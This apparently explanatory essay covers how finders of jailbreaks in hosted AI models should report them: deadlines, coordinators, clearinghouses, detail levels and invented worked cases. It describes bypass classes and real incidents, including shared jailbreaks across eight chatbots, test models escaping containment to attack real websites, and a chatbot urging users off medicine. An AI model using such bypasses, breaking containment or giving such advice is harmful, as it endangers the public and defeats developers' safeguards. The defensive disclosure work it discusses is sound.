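A finder has the strongest reason to tell a government when someone is already using a bypass to prepare an attack. The finder should then contact the police or another emergency authority as well as the developer, because people may be in danger even if the developer fixes its model.

Early notice also makes sense when a bypass provides substantial help, unavailable from other tools, in causing mass harm, even if nobody has misused it yet. The finder should tell the developer too, so it can start on a fix. A developer's silence is a further reason to go to a government, but only if the bypass is dangerous enough for the silence to matter. A narrow bypass that produces information available elsewhere meets none of these conditions.

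A technical body such as CAISI or UK AISI is a better first contact than a minister. Jassy's call reached people who could act within a day but were poorly placed to check the claim that quickly. Most finders cannot contact the Treasury secretary directly, though they may need to ask a technical body whether it takes reports from strangers.

The first message to a government should state which model is affected, how reliably the bypass works, what kind of help it gives and whether weaker public models give the same help. Anthropic made this comparison with other models in its calls on 12 June, but officials had already told the company that they would impose the controls. The message can leave out the working text and any dangerous output. The finder should send the developer a copy, so that the developer and the government are discussing the same evidence.

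## Who coordinates when one bypass works on several models?

Suppose a finder has a paragraph of text that gets dangerous help from four companies' models, and reports it to only one of the companies. That company retrains a classifier to block it. Anyone already using the bypass notices that it has stopped working and tries the other three models. If the company also announces what it fixed, people who had never heard of the technique may learn enough to try it elsewhere.

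When one flaw affects several software vendors, a coordinator can warn them all and help them agree on one release date. For AI bypasses, several organisations each do part of that job, and the finder has to work out which to use.

### Two bypasses, eight chatbots

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated a case like this. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two bypasses that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuzsmar reported one that affected eight services, and Jacob Liddle reported one that affected seven. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, 50 days after notifying the first five companies and 17 days after notifying X. The note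 lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for any contact with Microsoft.

CERT/CC wrote in its note that various vendors replied and changed their services, but it printed a reply only from DeepSeek and recorded that the other six sent none. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in its architecture. CERT/CC marked DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuzsmar's bypass, although the same note lists it among the affected services. Readers can't tell from the note which models were still exposed on the day of publication.

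Still, the finders did not have to find a contact at every company. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) also accepts reports of bypasses that affect a single model. In January 2025 it published a note about one that affected only ChatGPT-4o.

CERT/CC rated the two shared bypasses as low severity on their own, but thought their reach made an attack more likely. Its note described the general technique behind each. That was defensible for minor bypasses, but it would be a poor precedent for one that helps people build weapons, especially if some developers had only 17 days to prepare.

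Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, also has an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), fully operational since October 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team concentrates on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. A bypass of a consumer chatbot may therefore not be its most urgent work.

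### What FLARE-AI is meant to fix

FLARE-AI is an attempt to let a finder write one report and send it to everyone who needs it. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five recurring problems:

- **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic took reports, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
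- **Scope.** Each organisation accepts different problems and sorts them into different categories. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme.
- **Information.** The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Developers need to know the model's version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name.
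- **Sharing.** Eight of the 12 systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors.
- **Illegal material.** Few systems gave finders guidance on sexual images of children, where even the evidence may be illegal to possess or send.

A finder who reports one flaw to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

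On FLARE-AI, the finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

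FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' systems can read, and suggests recipients based on the models and type of flaw in the report. The finder can change the list, or download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default. Its suggestions can include public incident databases as well as developers. The design limits those databases to public information, but someone with a working bypass should still check the list.

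Longpre and colleagues describe a system that can reach dozens of organisations. When it launched on 1 July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, the finder got a list of suggested recipients and a file to send them. Zhu and colleagues said they were working on the missing connections. Ticking a developer's name therefore does not necessarily mean that the developer has received the report.

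VINCE, the CERT/CC platform, is one of the connected routes. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review incoming reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. This review matters because FLARE-AI picks developers from the models that the finder names. Someone who has tried a bypass on only one model will not know to name the others, and trying it on all of them means opening more accounts and probably breaking more terms of use. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says her colleagues can check across platforms. They can also issue CVE numbers, which would let rival developers confirm that they are discussing the same bypass.

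Easier reporting could create more work for the recipients. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. The researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI reported real flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

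### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel between developers. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All the member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

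In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used their information-sharing agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports, but this may be partly because the sharing is private.

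The update did not report how many bypasses the members had shared, how quickly, or whether anyone had fixed a model as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Even a yearly count would help and would give attackers almost no useful information.

One of the better-known uses of the channel has little to do with safeguards. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes an April announcement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models. The companies can cooperate when the same threat could hurt all of them. They have less reason to share a bypass, because a company that already has the fix gains little from helping the others.

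In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane revealed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But cooperating on safety does not necessarily mean that the companies promptly warn each other about bypasses.

The agreement's clearest limit is that it covers only Forum members. Of the eight services in CERT/CC's 2025 note, three came from developers outside the Forum: DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind Grok. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers. Outside finders also can't use the channel directly, so they depend on a member deciding to pass their report on.

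Competitors that exchange information can violate antitrust law, so they have reason to be cautious. The Frontier Model Forum says its procedures keep members compliant. In a May 2026 brief, it called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The case for such protections would be more persuasive if they also covered reports from outsiders.

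### One problem, four announcements

In a case from the summer of 2026, several developers learned of the same problem but did not agree on when to announce it. The problem was a containment failure during tests, not a bypass. Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for developers by having the models attack simulated companies. In May, some models reached the real internet and broke into outside organisations' systems.

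Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company name for one test without realising it matched a real website. Internet access was on, and a model targeted the real site in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. Irregular told the developers in late July. OpenAI dates its own notice to 29 July.

Anthropic made the problem public on 30 July. OpenAI followed on 4 August and Meta at about the same time, according to CybersecAsia. By 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had connected all three to Irregular. Google's involvement became public only on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the press had covered the incidents as separate breakouts by different companies' models, when they were largely one fault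 at one supplier.

Irregular held back its own account until its customers had spoken publicly. That is understandable, since it depends on them, but it left the public with a misleading picture for weeks. The delay did little damage to security because Irregular had fixed the fault before the first announcement.

The same schedule could be dangerous for a bypass. If the first developer announced a fix while three others were still working on theirs, attackers would have up to seven weeks to try the technique on the remaining models. The developers would need a shared date before which none of them described the technique, though their statements could differ. Irregular concluded that the industry needs clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, including rules, settled beforehand, for sharing evidence such as transcripts.

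### What a clearinghouse would add

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to handle a bypass from the first report to publication. It would check finders' identities, take reports year-round and grade them with a rubric that every frontier developer had helped write. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, finders could publish their work with credit and collect a reward.

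In a 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel summarise, 34 specialists also called for a coordination centre to get flaw reports to everyone affected. Several of the people involved later built FLARE-AI, which delivers reports but does not judge them or negotiate dates. The centre proposed in the paper would handle a wide range of AI flaws, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave's would specialise in bypasses. Specialisation seems better for the most dangerous cases, since staff who process complaints about biased answers do not need to see text that gets a model to help with a weapon.

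The table compares the clearinghouse's proposed work with what was available in 2026.

| Task | Closest existing arrangement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Taking reports from anyone | CERT/CC, partly through FLARE-AI | Staff who specialise in dangerous bypasses |
| Grading severity | Draft scales from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum | An independent body that applies one scale to every developer |
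| Warning all affected developers | CERT/CC and, for its members, the Forum | Notice to everyone on the same day |
| Sharing ways to fix the problem | The Forum | Access for other developers |
| Paying finders | Companies' own bounties and 0DIN | A shared fund |
| Publishing how fast each model gets fixed | None | Common figures |

Shared fixes could be the most valuable part of the clearinghouse, because a small company that has been warned of a problem may not know how to solve it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could securely host examples for developers to train their classifiers on. One company's fix would then help the others without making every detail public.

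### Would it create a bigger danger?

A collection of working bypasses would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, who could steal what they would otherwise have to discover themselves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. That answer works for software that only passes messages along, but a clearinghouse that grades bypasses has to read them, and the developers that receive them also keep copies.

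The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the text of each bypass once every affected developer had fixed the problem, keeping only dates and severity grades for its statistics. But old bypasses sometimes work on new models, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some are worth keeping for testing. Developers could keep these from the reports they had received. The clearinghouse would then hold live bypasses for weeks instead of years.

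Developers may also not want competitors to know where they are weak, since a rival could use the information in its sales pitch or, in an extreme case, take it to a government. The clearinghouse would not have to reveal who else was affected, because each company needs only the method and its own results. This offers limited protection, since a company that has the method can try it on a competitor's model in a few minutes. Agreed rules against public use during the embargo would help more. Anthropic's cyber programme already lets finders tell other vendors, so at least one developer considers the risk tolerable.

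Funding is a harder problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund the rewards, but the clearinghouse would also need expert staff and secure computers. If developers paid for everything, they might cut their support after embarrassing figures. Governments could contribute, as CISA did when it sponsored CERT/CC's 2025 note, but their money can make foreign finders and developers suspicious. Fixed contributions agreed several years ahead would give the clearinghouse some independence from both. It should send warnings about bypasses even to developers that refuse to pay, because most of the people a bypass endangers are not those developers' customers.

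Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each one had an independent 1% chance of leaking a bypass during the embargo, a made-up figure for illustration, telling eight developers would give about an 8% chance of a leak (1 − 0.99^8). Telling 100, roughly the number of vendors in the PHP2Shell embargo, would give a 63% chance.

The number for a bypass of hosted models is probably closer to eight, because there are few frontier developers and their customers have nothing to install. The seven extra percentage points matter. But if the finder tells only one developer, the other seven models stay open indefinitely to anyone who finds the same bypass. Telling all eight developers looks like the better choice for a serious bypass that clearly works on all their models. The case is weaker for developers whose models nobody has tested. They could first get a harmless version of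 the test and receive the dangerous details only if it succeeded.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also notify the relevant governments, at the same time as the developers, but most bypasses are not serious enough to justify that. If China's vulnerability rules cover bypasses, telling a Chinese developer might also mean telling the Chinese state within two days. CERT/CC contacted DeepSeek on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which was reasonable for low-severity bypasses. The decision would be much harder for a technique that unlocked serious help with cyberattacks, because DeepSeek's users could still exploit the weakness if the company were not told.

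A clearinghouse would depend on developers acting on its warnings, and some may not want a record of receiving them. It could still warn developers without their agreement, as CERT/CC does, and publish that they had not replied.

### When the weights are public

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and the company can't recall it. A finder may therefore wonder whether reporting a bypass would do any good.

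There is some, because many people use such a model through a company that runs it for them. Three groups can still reduce the danger:

- **The publisher** can strengthen the next release and warn people about the current one. It may also be able to supply a classifier for others to run alongside the model.
- **Hosting companies** that run the model for customers can add their own filters, watch for the technique and close abusive accounts. Sites that only distribute the files can attach a warning or stop offering a version, although this does not affect copies that people already have.
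- **Businesses that build on the model** can filter what their product accepts and produces. They may not realise that they are exposed if they bought the product from a supplier or adapted the model themselves.

Carnegie Mellon University similarly warns, in its account of FLARE-AI, that a flaw in one model may be present in dozens of products built on the same technology. A finder is unlikely to know which products those are. The publisher and the hosting companies will know some of the largest users, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact others. But a warning sent to hundreds of businesses is hard to keep private, so it should describe the type of harm and the recommended protection and leave out the text of the bypass.

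None of this stops someone who has downloaded the model and wants dangerous help. That person could also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, so any single bypass matters less than it would for a hosted model. Keeping the method quiet mainly avoids helping people who lack the skill or equipment to retrain the model.

The finder should also consider developers whose weights are not public. Attackers can refine a bypass on a downloaded model for as long as they like, with nobody monitoring their account, and then try it on a hosted one. If it works there, the hosted model's developer can block it for every user, which the downloaded model's publisher cannot do.

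## In what order, how fast and in how much detail should a finder disclose?

A finder who knows which developers, coordinators and officials could act on a bypass still has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait and what to publish. ISO/IEC 29147 leaves these decisions open for outsiders. But several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published the rules they follow when they find flaws themselves, and anyone can adopt those rules. When OpenAI and Anthropic report flaws, they make stricter demands than they allow outside finders to make of them.

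### Policies to borrow

Transluce's policy fits safeguard failures best. Under version 1.0, dated 27 August 2026, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and goes public within 60 days of that notice. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If a bypass may also work on other models, Transluce may tell other developers and the platforms that host the affected models.

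The exceptions matter as much as the limit. Transluce may:

- withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the model;
- keep back some of the working prompts, so that it can check a fix later;
- give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers;
- depart from the policy when it has signed an NDA in exchange for privileged access.

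Disclosing a flaw without notifying a hostile developer protects the finder and gives other companies a reason to offer safe harbour. But this would be hard to justify for a bypass of weapons safeguards, because the people in danger are mostly not the developer's customers. A finder who fears retaliation could ask a coordinator to pass the report to the developer.

Transluce wrote its policy to satisfy requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, issued the standard on 4 December 2025. As Transluce describes requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. That description includes no waiting time, so two evaluators could probably comply with very different ones. Outsiders can still hold each evaluator to the terms it publishes.

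An evaluator may still hesitate to enforce a deadline against a company whose access it needs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot account for an evaluator's hope of future access, and that its employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. One evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer was "No". Bak-Coleman was criticising the standard's independence rules, not its disclosure rule, but an evaluator hoping for access or a job would have a reason to keep extending the deadline.

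Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for reports made from 1 January 2027, while OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadlines.

| | Transluce, for AI systems | Anthropic, for others' software | OpenAI, for others' software |
|---|---|---|---|
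| Usual wait before publication | Up to 60 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest, or until a patch if sooner | No set time, and normally only with consent |
| Extension | By agreement, if the developer is trying | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing | Not needed |
| Attackers already using the flaw | No separate rule | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish without consent |
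| No reply | The 60 days still run | Tries a coordinator after 15 days and keeps the deadline | May publish or tell others |
| Full technical details | Withheld if they mainly help attackers | Usually 30 days after a patch | Not specified |

Anthropic's current limit is 90 days. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit was based on the assumption that people wrote fixes at human speed and that different people rarely found the same flaw. Anthropic now sees flaws rediscovered more often, and AI can help write patches. A deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder regularly lets it pass, and Anthropic disclosed that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication. It gave their maintainers another 30 days.

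OpenAI's policy allows it to publish a flaw without the vendor's permission if the vendor is unreachable, seems unlikely to act or has not been diligent after hearing about the flaw. OpenAI may also take the flaw to CISA or a national response team without the vendor's consent. Participants in OpenAI's own biology bounty have neither right. OpenAI also generally avoids joining other companies' bounties. It gives no reason, but joining one would often mean accepting the vendor's rules on publication.

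Anthropic's position is similarly one-sided, since its cyber programme for bypasses sets no date after which a finder may publish regardless. Both companies could reply that publishing a weapons bypass is more dangerous than publishing most software flaws. That is a good reason to keep the method secret, but it doesn't explain why the developer should get unlimited time. A company that can update a hosted model for everyone at once should need less time than a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

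### How evaluators work in practice

UK AISI relies on cooperation more than deadlines. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The statement sets no date for a fix or publication. The institute later published general findings, such as how long its experts needed to find a universal bypass.

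This probably works because the companies want to be tested again and a government body can take a complaint to senior people. A finder with no relationship to the company has neither advantage, so waiting as patiently as the institute does would be risky.

FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it has no guarantee that a company will act on a finding. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. At that scale, separate reports with separate deadlines would make little sense. A finder would do better to send the developer one report on the shared weakness, with a few representative examples, and then retest the whole group of bypasses after the fix.

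SecureBio published its summary on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the model's release, and it could describe the weak layer because OpenAI had already dealt with it. This is a good example of how to publish after a fix, but SecureBio had a contract and early access.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation and science department (ISED) similarly advises evaluators in general to practise "selective disclosure", which means leaving out details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil an evaluation. It also asks them to report their uncertainty and possible sources of error. A finder who withholds the working text should take care to report both, since readers can't check the claim themselves.

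### How quickly do developers fix bypasses?

Any deadline should be based on how long a competent developer needs to fix a bypass, but nobody has published a set of fix times comparable to Project Zero's for software vulnerabilities, only scattered cases.

| Case | Time | Why it may not be typical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber bypass of Fable 5, June 2026 | Under three weeks to a new classifier and the model's return | The model was offline and the US government was involved |
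| Weak biology safeguards in an early GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | Under three weeks, within SecureBio's testing period | The model was unreleased and the tester was invited |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | One business day | They combined conventional security flaws with hijacking of the agent |
| More than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not published | UK AISI had deep non-public access |
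| Two bypasses shared by several chatbots, 2025 | Some vendors made changes within 50 days | CERT/CC did not say which vendors had finished |
| Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI, October 2025 | No answer after ten months | The company may have acted without replying |

*Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, describes the two 2025 ChatGPT Agent cases. The impressive one-day fix is the least relevant figure in the table, because CAISI had found ways to take over another person's session, not a way to get forbidden answers. Whittaker also credits close access and live signals from the classifiers with making fixes faster, but an outsider who emails a report can't offer the developer either.

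These cases suggest that a well-staffed developer can usually protect a hosted model within three weeks when it treats the problem as urgent. They provide very little evidence about how developers handle ordinary reports from strangers, and the successes all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Thirty days therefore looks demanding but feasible for a serious bypass, and 60 days looks generous.

A finder should ask for effective protection by the deadline rather than a permanent fix. Banning abusive accounts may take hours and a new classifier may take days or weeks, but better training may have to wait for the next model. If the classifier blocks the technique and its close variants, the developer can take longer to retrain.

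### Should severity change the deadline?

A single deadline is simple because the developer knows the date from the first message, and nobody has to agree on a severity rating before the countdown begins. Transluce's 60-day deadline has this advantage, as do the older deadlines of CERT/CC and Project Zero.

The case for varying the deadline by severity is that a bypass for making a nerve agent deserves more attention than one for writing spam. Anthropic's software policy gives maintainers less time for more severe flaws. But Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a high-severity flaw medium. AI developers already have reasons to underrate bypasses, so a finder should choose the severity rating, explain it in the first message and change it only if the developer supplies new facts.

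The usual penalty when a developer misses a deadline is publication, but the worse the bypass, the more harm publication could do. Applying the penalty strictly would threaten the public most when the developer had been slowest. The finder can avoid this by giving the developer less time to fix a more severe bypass, and also publishing less detail about it if the developer misses the deadline. For a weapons bypass, the finder might ask for protection within 30 days and promise to keep the bypass's existence secret for no more than 60, but never threaten to publish the method.

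Those figures come from Anthropic and Transluce respectively, but neither combines them this way. An announcement without details is a weaker threat than publishing an exploit, and a critic could reasonably call it too weak, but it still gives customers, journalists and regulators something to ask about.

### When should the clock start?

Transluce counts from the day it notifies the developer. Counting from the day the developer acknowledges the report seems fairer if the message went to the wrong team or a spam folder.

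Counting from a company's acknowledgement rather than from the finder's report makes little difference if the company responds promptly. Anthropic promises to acknowledge conventional security reports within three business days, so a 60-day limit would end a few days later. But counting from acknowledgement would give the most time to unresponsive companies, which deserve it least. SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, so if the clock required a human answer, it would still not have started ten months later.

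The better rule is to start the disclosure period at notification but require the finder to make a serious attempt to reach someone. The finder should try a second address within the first few days and keep copies of both messages.

The first message often should not contain the working text, because the finder doesn't yet know who reads the inbox. The developer then can't start on a fix until it supplies a secure channel. The deadline should still run from the first message, provided that message describes the danger and offers the details on request. Otherwise a developer could delay disclosure indefinitely by never asking for them. If the finder takes a week to answer such a request, the deadline should be extended by a week.

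### How much detail, and who needs it?

The reading-club assistant's universal bypass, a paragraph that makes it reveal almost any novel's ending, safely illustrates the levels of detail.

| Level | What the finder publishes | Who gains | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reading-club assistant has a universal bypass | The public and policymakers | Almost nothing |
| Affected models | The assistant's name, version and test dates | Customers, hosting companies and regulators | A target |
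| Class of technique | The bypass uses text placed before the question | Other developers and researchers | A place to start looking |
| Redacted examples | A conversation with the paragraph and the ending blacked out | Journalists and others who doubt the claim | Sometimes enough clues to rebuild the method |
| Working prompts | The whole paragraph | Researchers who want to repeat the test | A finished tool that needs no skill |

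Many people benefit from knowing that a safeguard failure exists and which models it affects. The finder could never contact them all individually, but can publish this information. Working prompts are useful to far fewer defenders, mainly developers and qualified researchers, and the finder can usually send the prompts to them privately.

The class of technique is the hardest level of detail to judge. Disclosing it helps a small developer check its own model, but PHP2Shell showed how little information a skilled team with an AI model needs to work from. A finder could tell other developers the class at once and the public only after the affected models are protected. Before announcing a serious bypass, the finder would be wise to ask someone who already has permission to see it, such as a member of the developer's team, to try to rebuild the method from the draft announcement.

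If a finder redacts the dangerous words in a prompt, its structure may still be visible, and that structure may be what gets past the safeguards. Retyping a short, harmless extract is safer than blacking out lines in a screenshot.

A finder who withholds some examples can also use them to test the fix, and Transluce reserves the right to do this. Suppose the finder has 30 versions of a prompt and sends the developer 20, all of which fail after the fix. If seven of the other ten still work, the developer has blocked the examples it saw but not the technique. For a weapons bypass, though, the finder should hand over the remaining versions as soon as the test is done, because each is a working attack.

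Outputs such as weapons instructions should stay private permanently, because they remain dangerous after a fix and users don't need them to protect themselves. Transluce similarly allows itself to withhold weapons details and other content that would mainly benefit malicious people, and sets no deadline for releasing them. Withholding an output means outsiders must take the finder's word for how dangerous it was, but an expert with the right security arrangements can read it and publish a verdict without repeating the content. The finder should keep as few copies as possible and agree with the developer or a government body on when to destroy them.

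### A universal biological-weapons bypass on three developers' models

In this invented case, which uses real reporting routes, a university researcher finds one piece of text that gets hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to give dangerous help with biology.

| Day | What the researcher does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops producing answers, records the models, dates, tries and successes, and secures the evidence | Inference |
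| 0 | Tells all three developers the domain, the reliability and the proposed dates, without the working text | Transluce may notify every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose doing it simultaneously |
| 0 | Sends the same summary to CAISI or UK AISI | Inference |
| 1–3 | Gives each developer the text through a secure channel, and tries a second contact where there is no reply | Inference |
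| 7 | Asks CERT/CC or the government institute to reach any developer that is still silent | Anthropic uses a coordinator after 15 days. The earlier date is inference |
| 14 | Asks for progress and whether logs show anyone else using the method | Inference |
| 30 | Expects protection on all three models | Anthropic's limit for serious software flaws, applied here by inference |
| 60 | Publishes the existence, domain, models, dates and results of the fixes | Transluce's limit |
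| Afterwards | Keeps the working text and the answers private | Transluce's exception for dangerous information |

Telling the three developers one at a time would be a mistake. If each needed 20 days and the researcher waited for one to finish before telling the next, the last model would stay vulnerable for 60 days instead of 20. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's plan for AI-found software flaws lets the maintainers decide who learns first. That works when one team maintains the faulty code, but here no developer has a right to decide when the others are told.

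The researcher should send the notices before signing the NDA for OpenAI's biology programme. The researcher could ask OpenAI for written permission to tell the others, but should not delay the notices to get it. Google's general security contact is a better first attempt than a thumbs-down button, even though Google's programme excludes bypasses. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so one might warn the others, but the researcher cannot know whether any of them has done so.

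The developers or a government institute should do most of the testing on day 30. If the researcher repeats the original test, the model will produce dangerous material again each time the fix fails. The researcher could instead ask a harmless substitute question, chosen with the developers, which would give some independent evidence of whether the fix works.

For a bypass this dangerous, sending a short summary to a government technical body on the first day seems worth the risk. Some people would leave governments out for the first week, especially if all three companies reply within hours, and the Fable 5 shutdown is a serious argument for their view.

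If two developers finish by day 60 and the third hasn't but is making a real effort, Transluce's terms allow more time by agreement. Fourteen days, the extension Anthropic gives software maintainers, is a sensible length. If the third isn't trying, the researcher could announce that the bypass still works on one model, and name that model only to governments. The researcher should also wait to name the two developers that have finished, since that might identify the third by elimination. Others would name the third developer on day 60, because a deadline loses its force if developers can miss it without embarrassment. For a biological bypass, it seems better to wait a little longer before naming the developer, but not indefinitely.

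### A narrow cyber bypass that weaker models match

An independent programmer gets a leading hosted model to write an exploit for one well-known flaw in old web software. The model should have refused. Two weaker public models write an equally good exploit without any bypass.

On **day 0**, the programmer should run the comparison and save the results, because any of the models could change the next day. The comparison is the most important evidence in the case because, under Anthropic's draft severity scale, the rating would drop to zero if existing tools produced matching output.

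On **day 1**, the programmer reports the bypass to the developer, attaches the comparison and proposes a publication date. The programmer doesn't need to contact a government. Other developers need to hear only if the technique also gets past their safeguards, since there is nothing to fix in a model that is meant to answer the request. All of this is inference, although it fits Transluce's policy, under which Transluce promises advance notice mainly for bypasses that give attackers meaningful help.

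By **day 15**, the programmer sends a reminder if necessary and asks the developer whether the technique works on harder tasks. The developer can check this more safely than an outsider. If it does work, the bypass is no longer narrow, and the programmer should switch to the slower, more secretive process for serious bypasses.

If the answer is no, day 45 is a reasonable date to name the model and publish the class of technique and the comparison. The date comes from Anthropic's limit for less severe software flaws. The programmer can add the working text once the developer has fixed the bypass or said it won't.

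A reporting channel's terms can override this schedule. Anthropic's cyber programme lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. A programmer who submits a report there and publishes on day 45 without agreement would break those terms. It would be better to settle the date before sending the details.

Many security researchers would publish on day 1, reasoning that an attacker can already get the exploit from the weaker models. They may be right about this exploit. The argument for waiting is that the same trick could unlock something worse, now or on the developer's next model, and that a few weeks' delay would do the public almost no harm. Someone who thinks that risk is real might never publish the exact text of the bypass, even after a fix, because it can still work on later models.

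### A behavioural flaw that users should know about

A consumer group finds that, without anyone bypassing its safeguards, a popular chatbot often encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine if they complain about it for long enough. The chatbot did this in 34 of 200 test conversations (17%). Given the margin of error, the true rate for such conversations is roughly 12% to 22%.

The users are the people in danger here, and they can protect themselves as soon as they know about the flaw, while an attacker gains nothing from its disclosure. Transluce's tests for behavioural flaws therefore favour early publication, unless the developer is likely to act within days.

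The group could therefore send its findings to the developer on **day 1**, ask for corrections and say that it will publish in a week. The notice is more to check accuracy than to get a fix, since the developer might show that the group tested an old version or used a setting that few people see. On **day 8**, the group publishes the rate, the method, the model's version and enough of the conversations for readers to judge them, with personal information removed. It should also tell users to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before changing their medicine. On about **day 38**, it repeats the test and reports whether the rate has fallen. Transluce supplies the questions to ask, but these dates are inference.

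If the group learns that people are already being harmed, it should publish the same day and send the developer a copy. Others would wait 30 days so that the announcement could direct users to a safer version. That makes sense for a minor flaw such as excessive flattery, but when the flaw involves medicine, waiting a month could hurt people who would have stopped relying on the chatbot if they had known.

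A finder can sometimes disclose a flaw openly but should withhold the examples. Transluce also counts extremism and the sexual grooming of minors as behavioural flaws, and transcripts of either could themselves be harmful. A finder can promptly warn parents that a chatbot behaves badly with children while describing the conversations only in general terms.

### A serious bypass whose developer does not answer

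A freelance researcher finds a universal bypass that gets a hosted model to help plan and carry out cyberattacks. No other public model helps as much. The developer publishes a contact address but doesn't reply to the researcher.

| Day | What the researcher does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the danger, offers the details and states that the 60 days have begun | Transluce counts from notification |
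| 3 | Sends the report again to the security team or another published contact | Inference |
| 7 | Gives CAISI or UK AISI a summary without the working text | Inference |
| 15 | Takes the case to CERT/CC and tells the developer | Anthropic's rule for maintainers that do not respond |
| 30 | Warns companies that host or resell the model, describing the harm but not the technique | Transluce may tell hosting platforms. The date is inference |
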